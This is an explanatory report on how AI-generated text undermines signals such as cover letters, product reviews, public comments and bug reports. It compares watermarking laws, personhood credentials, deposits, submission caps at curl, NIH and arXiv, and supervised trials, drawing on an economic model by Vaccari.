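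More accurate detectors wouldn't settle how to judge text that both a person and an AI worked on. An applicant may write a draft, ask AI to reorganise it and then rewrite half of the result. Detectors can estimate how closely the final version resembles AI-generated text, but people must still decide how much help is too much. A university that allows help with grammar but not with ideas can't enforce that rule by checking style alone, because the ideas may have come from AI even if the student wrote every sentence.

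### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China have all passed rules on marking AI-generated content, but California's leave out text:

| | Main duty | Does it cover text? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | AI companies must add marks that machines can read; some publishers must add visible labels | Yes, with exceptions | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
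| California, AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies must add hidden marks and offer a free tool for checking them | No, only images, audio and video | August 2026, after an amendment delayed it from January |
| China, labelling measures | AI services must add visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata; platforms must check for them | Yes | 1 September 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, set the later date for older AI systems in Europe, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That extension ended on 2 December. The law firm Cobalt says nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before August. According to Faegre Drinker, breaking the rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

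About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules. The code's drafters set a 200-token threshold for text because watermarking could make shorter passages worse, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). Many product reviews are shorter than that. Although Anthropic watermarks translations, the Commission's guidelines also exempt them, along with computer code and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning, as Stephenson Harwood explains.

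These duties fall mainly on AI companies. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, people and organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, and text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rules take account of whether a person has reviewed the text and accepts editorial responsibility. A job applicant in Berlin might therefore send a letter with a hidden watermark, but Article 50 doesn't require her to tell the employer that AI wrote it.

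California's law, as amended in 2025, will require large online platforms to show users any available provenance data, starting in 2027. Starting in 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer a way to record that data in new devices. If these deadlines hold, signed photographs could become common enough that a missing signature would be some reason to doubt a photograph.

China's measures place the most duties on platforms. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and show a warning when they find one. If a file has no label but shows other signs of AI, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content. But a label in a file's metadata is easily lost when someone copies the text into an email, and a suspicion based on style has the same weaknesses as any other detector's result.

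Hidden marks help ordinary people only if somebody displays them. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge expects AI companies to need platforms' cooperation for this. Pasquarelli also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, so platforms that earn money from attention may not be eager to help.

### Why photographs suit marking better than cover letters

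A photograph of a flooded street is evidence because a camera recorded light from that street. An AI-generated picture is no evidence of a flood, so knowing the picture's origin tells viewers most of what they need to know. A signature also helps the photographer. If a politician calls the photograph fake, a newspaper can produce the signed original, even if most people have only seen unsigned copies. The politician can still claim that somebody staged the scene, but can less easily exploit the liar's dividend by blaming AI.

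An employer reads a cover letter to judge whether the applicant can do the job, and knowing whether AI wrote the letter may not help much with that. A nurse might describe her experience in Polish and ask Claude to translate it. Her whole letter would carry a watermark, although every fact and idea in it is hers. Another applicant might take his ideas from a chatbot and put them in his own words, which would leave no watermark. An employer who rejected watermarked letters would turn away the nurse but not the other applicant.

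A perfect mark could, however, restore the letter's value as a signal. In the earlier example, a good letter originally took a weak applicant 12 units of effort but was worth only 10. If employers could reliably recognise unaided letters and rewarded only those, AI would no longer reduce the effort needed to earn that reward, and weak applicants would again have no reason to write a good letter. The Dutch recruiters who learned which students had written their letters without ChatGPT favoured those students.

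But the mark would have to survive rewriting. If turning an AI draft into an unmarked letter took a weak applicant only 3 units, every weak applicant would send one, and the employer would again learn nothing from a good letter. If writing an unaided letter in English took the able nurse 12 units, she would not send one, so the employer would not learn of her ability even if the mark were perfect.

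Marks are no better suited to reviews, citations and testimony, where readers need to know whether the content is true. Someone who reviews a product she has used may ask AI to correct her spelling, so a mark on her review wouldn't show that it was fake. An invented reference is equally useless whether a person or a model made it up. The Supreme Court of New South Wales bans AI-generated witness statements, and a watermark could help reveal a violation, but the judge would still need to find out whether the statement was true.

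## Can signals be tied to real people, events and costs?

A watermark carries information about a text, but readers often care more about the person who sent it. Some remedies therefore leave the text alone and ask the sender for something AI can't write, such as a receipt, an identity check or a morning in an exam hall. AI can still write everything that accompanies the proof, so each design is only as useful as the fact it establishes:

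| Design | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | The account's owner paid for the product | Whether her opinion is honest |
| Personhood credential | A real, distinct person holds the account | Whether she is telling the truth |
| Signed diploma | A particular university awarded the degree | How much the graduate learned |
| Fee, deposit or limit | The sender gave something up | Whether the message is any good |
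| Supervised test or work trial | This person did this task unaided | How well she does everything else |

### Proof of an event

A shopping site can label a review a verified purchase if it matches an order in the site's records. A chatbot can't create the order, but a seller can refund the buyer, as the Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups did.

Verified purchase gives the least protection where an extra sale costs the seller least. Those sellers had to give away the product itself, but a hotel with an empty room gives up very little, so it can fake a stay for not much more than the booking site's commission.

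Honest reviews from real customers can mislead too, if the seller chooses whom to invite to write them. Suppose a product satisfies 60 of its 100 buyers, and the seller invites 54 of the satisfied buyers but only 8 of the other 40. If everyone invited writes an honest review, 87 percent of the reviews will be favourable. A site can prevent this by inviting every buyer itself.

### Proof of a person

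Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way for people to prove that they are real without revealing who they are. A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real, distinct person. It would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
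2. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
3. When she opens an account on a website, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential. The proof reveals neither her name nor which credential she has.
4. The phone also sends a code that is always the same for that website but different for every other one. The website can refuse her a second account, but two websites that compare codes can't tell that they share a user.

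Such a system would protect large counts of comments much better than small ones. In the 2017 fight over net neutrality, it would have limited the 19-year-old who submitted millions of comments to one. The broadband industry's campaign could have rented credentials from willing people, but if each rented for $5, its 8.5 million comments would have cost an extra $42.5 million, ten times what the campaign spent. At the same price, renting 85 credentials to send 85 letters to the Bay Area's air regulator would have cost only $425.

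The credential also can't show that a letter signed "Maria Lopez" came from Maria Lopez, because it is designed to hide the holder's name. It doesn't keep AI out either, since people can hand their credentials to software that writes and posts for them. If a website accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts.

The best-known system in use is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns them into a code, and the system rejects anyone whose code it already has. This makes it difficult to register twice, but many people don't want to give a company a scan of their eyes. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data there.

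### Proof from an issuer

A university can sign a diploma in much the same way as a camera signs a photograph. The graduate keeps the signed file and sends it to employers, whose software checks the signature and looks up whether the university has withdrawn the degree. Since 2019, Singapore's schools and universities have issued certificates that employers can check online. For a nurse's licence, the lookup matters more than the signature, because a hospital needs to know whether she may still practise.

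A digital signature lets employers check with almost no effort that a university issued a diploma, which once took a phone call. But a sham university can sign its own diplomas, so employers also need a reliable list of genuine universities. A thief who steals a real university's signing key can produce any number of diplomas that pass the check until the university revokes the key.

### Fees and deposits

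Now that AI has made writing easy, a receiver can charge senders a fee to have their work read. Suppose a software company pays $500 for each real security flaw that outsiders report, and that a careful researcher's reports are right 90 percent of the time and a careless sender's 5 percent. With no fee, the careless sender expects to make $25 per report, so he keeps sending them.

A fee of more than $25 would stop the careless sender, but the careful researcher would also have to pay it every time. A $50 deposit, refunded when a report proves genuine, works better because it costs the careless sender $47.50 on average and the careful researcher only $5. The deposit therefore meets Spence's condition for a believable signal, which a flat fee fails because it costs everyone the same.

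But somebody still has to judge each message, so deposits don't remove the work of checking. They also give a dishonest judge a reason to reject good reports and keep the money. And they don't stop a flood of accurate messages, which is what the curl project now faces.

### Bounties and limits in practice

In September 2025, when curl still paid for security reports, it was getting three or four a week, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. By the following January, the share that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15 percent to less than 5, according to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU (2026). The project then stopped paying, and in July it took no reports so that its maintainers could rest. Yet for several days in October, even though curl no longer paid for reports, about ten arrived every day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of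 24 October 2026. That is about twenty times the rate in September 2025.

Ending the payments evidently didn't stop the flood of reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that curl can't disregard accurate reports just because AI helped produce them. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes outsiders will help assess them. People can also see what others have already reported, which may reduce duplicates.

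Google's problem looks more like curl's in 2025. In October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty programme, after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Refusing these reports protects reviewers completely, but it also shuts out people who have found serious flaws.

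Other institutions instead limit how many submissions each person can make. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, with exceptions for some training and conference grants, as Ohio State University explains. Some researchers had used AI tools to file more than 40 in a single round, according to *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

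When applications are limited, sending one means giving up the chance to send another. A researcher with 40 drafts must choose among them and will probably send the best. But a researcher with only one poor idea gives up nothing by sending it, so a limit reduces the number of applications more reliably than it improves their quality.

ArXiv introduced its own limit on 1 October 2026, after monthly submissions had doubled in two years. Each person may now submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once, Gault (2026) reports. Submissions rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Because October is a day longer, the daily average rose by only about 1 percent.

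One month is too short to show much about what would have happened without the limit. ArXiv's moderators mainly wanted relief from a fairly small group of authors who submit many poor papers, and total submissions might barely change even if those authors submitted far fewer. The blogger telescoper (2026) immediately pointed out that co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

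AI isn't always the cause of rising application numbers. Applications for the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers rose by 60 percent in a year, to 7,710, and only about one in twenty can be funded. But the council had also widened eligibility from two to seven years after a PhD to any time up to ten years after (Research POP, *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%*, 2026). In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) attributes growing competition in Britain partly to tighter budgets.

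A funder that doesn't want to limit applications can have AI read them. In one British call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half of the applications before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After protests, the organisers agreed to look at every application again, which took back some of any time the software had saved.

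### Supervised tests and work trials

A supervised test restores the effort that AI had removed, because the candidate must do the work herself. Chirikov's grade data suggest that supervision protects grades. Professional bodies have drawn a similar conclusion. The accountancy body ACCA decided in late 2025 to end remote exams for most candidates from March 2026 because cheating with AI was hard to prevent.

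Exams reward people who work well under pressure, which isn't always what an employer needs. A work trial can resemble the job more closely, but it takes longer. If twenty employers each ask an applicant for an unpaid half-day, she gives up ten working days. A paid trial for a short list of applicants is fairer, although the employer still needs another way to choose the short list.

### Informative signals that cost too much

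Employers who use trials usually still look at written work, and Vaccari models both together. In his model, applicants are either able or weak, and they choose whether to buy AI help, how much written work to submit, and how much supervised evidence to provide. Employers see the work and the evidence, but not who used AI.

He finds that AI can make people worse off even when applicants' work remains as informative as before. An invented example with no trial shows why. Being thought able is worth 10, and able applicants stand out by submitting so many pages that matching them would cost a weak applicant the full 10. The costs per page in the right-hand column include the price of an AI tool, which several companies sell at cost.

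| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per page, able applicant | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Cost per page, weak applicant | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Pages needed to stand out | 5 | 12.5 |
| Able applicant's total cost | 5 | 8.75 |

Employers can tell the two groups apart in both columns, but each able applicant spends 3.75 more with AI. The AI companies make no profit, so nobody gains what she loses. In general,

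cost of standing out = prize × (able applicant's cost per page / weak applicant's cost per page)

AI lowers the cost of every page, but it also raises that ratio from one half to seven eighths. If it cut both costs in the same proportion, able applicants would write more pages at the same total cost.

AI companies may profit from this race. Vaccari shows that a company can gain by improving its tool for weak applicants, even though they buy nothing from it, because able applicants must then produce more to stand out and so buy more help. In one example, the improved tool adds 17 percent to the output needed to stand out. The extra output and the cost of developing the tool outweigh the effort it saves, so people are worse off than with the older tools, though still better off than with none.

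These losses depend on the assumption that written work is useful only for impressing employers. If a detailed proposal also helps someone plan the job, some of the extra effort is worthwhile. The model also treats ability as fixed and assumes that AI narrows the gap in effort between able and weak applicants. Cowgill and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI sometimes helps experts more, and in that case standing out could take less effort.

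### When a longer trial reveals less

Vaccari's most surprising result is that a supervised trial can leave employers knowing less than they would without one if it costs a weak applicant slightly less than the full 10. A trial that costs a weak applicant the full 10 separates the two groups by itself.

In his example, 95 percent of applicants are able and a single company sells AI help. Without a trial, able applicants need a lot of written work to stand out, so the company earns most by serving them, and employers can tell who is able. If a new rule makes employers offer a trial that costs weak applicants 9, able applicants need very little written work on top of it, and selling to them earns the company less. The company then redesigns and reprices its tool for weak applicants instead.

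A weak applicant will spend up to 9.5 to pass for an average one, because an applicant chosen at random is so likely to be able. The trial takes 9 of that, and the AI tool helps her match the written work that able applicants submit. Able applicants have no reason to submit better work. Slightly better work wouldn't set them apart, because a weak applicant with AI can produce it for less than they can by hand. Much better work would take more than the 0.5 they would gain from standing out. Everyone therefore submits the same work, completes the same trial and gets the same assessment.

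This result depends on a company with enough control over its market to choose whom to serve. If several companies sold the same tool at cost, able applicants would stand out again. It also depends on someone other than the employer imposing the trial, since an employer who foresaw the company's response wouldn't pay for a trial that made assessments worse. Where his model allows several outcomes, Vaccari selects the one that applicants prefer. He proves that the reversal is possible for some combinations of costs, but he doesn't show that it is common. Still, it gives anyone who imposes a test a reason to make it hard enough to work without the written application.

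### Who pays for the proof

Requiring proof always burdens someone, often an honest person. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and many others have one but no suitable phone. If a regulator accepted comments only from people with a credential, it would stop hearing from some of the people its decisions affect most. A $50 deposit is trivial for a consultant but could be a week's food budget for a student who has found a real flaw.

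Privacy is harder to protect than the mathematics of personhood credentials suggests. If a nurse wants to warn the public about her hospital anonymously, a credential showing that she is one of its 2,000 employees would make her warning more believable without revealing which employee she is. But if readers also want proof that she works nights in intensive care, only a dozen people may fit that description, and her managers could probably guess who she is. Verified reviews create a similar privacy problem, because a customer can't review a pregnancy test or an antidepressant without the site having a record that links her account to the purchase.

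Whoever issues the proof gains power over the people who need it. An issuer could charge too much, refuse an unpopular group or cancel a critic's credential. A dishonest government could issue a million credentials for people who don't exist, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the credentials hide their holders' identities. That would be debasement in the strict sense, by the one party able to guarantee the signal. Competing issuers would limit this power but make it easier for one person to collect several credentials.

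### Matching the proof to the signal

These costs are worth bearing only where enough depends on the signal and no cheaper check will do. The following matches are a judgment from the evidence for each design:

| Signal | What is at stake | Cheapest useful check | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Little for each shopper, a lot for the site | The site's own sales records | Verified purchase, with an invitation to every buyer |
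| Numbers of public comments | A policy that affects many people | One proof of personhood per comment | Personhood credentials from more than one issuer |
| Degrees and licences | Years of work, or patients' safety | A digital signature and a current register | Signed records, backed by supervised exams |
| Applications for small jobs | A few hundred dollars | The applicant's record on the site | A short paid first stage for newcomers |
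| Applications for long-term jobs | Years of salary | A few hours of supervised work | Paid trials for a short list |
| Papers, grant proposals and bug reports | Experts' time | An expert's reading | Limits per person, with exceptions for urgent cases |
| Witness statements | Somebody's money or freedom | Questioning the witness | A named person who answers under oath |

Public comments need proof of personhood only when officials count them. An argument about the cost of a gas heater is equally good whoever sends it, so an agency could read anonymous comments for their content but count only comments sent with a credential. People without documents could still explain how a rule would affect them, but their comments would not be counted.

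Anonymous tips can work the same way. An investigator who hears from an unnamed nurse can ask for the dates of the incidents and compare them with the hospital's records. That takes longer than checking a credential, but it tests whether the warning is true, and the nurse doesn't have to prove who she is.
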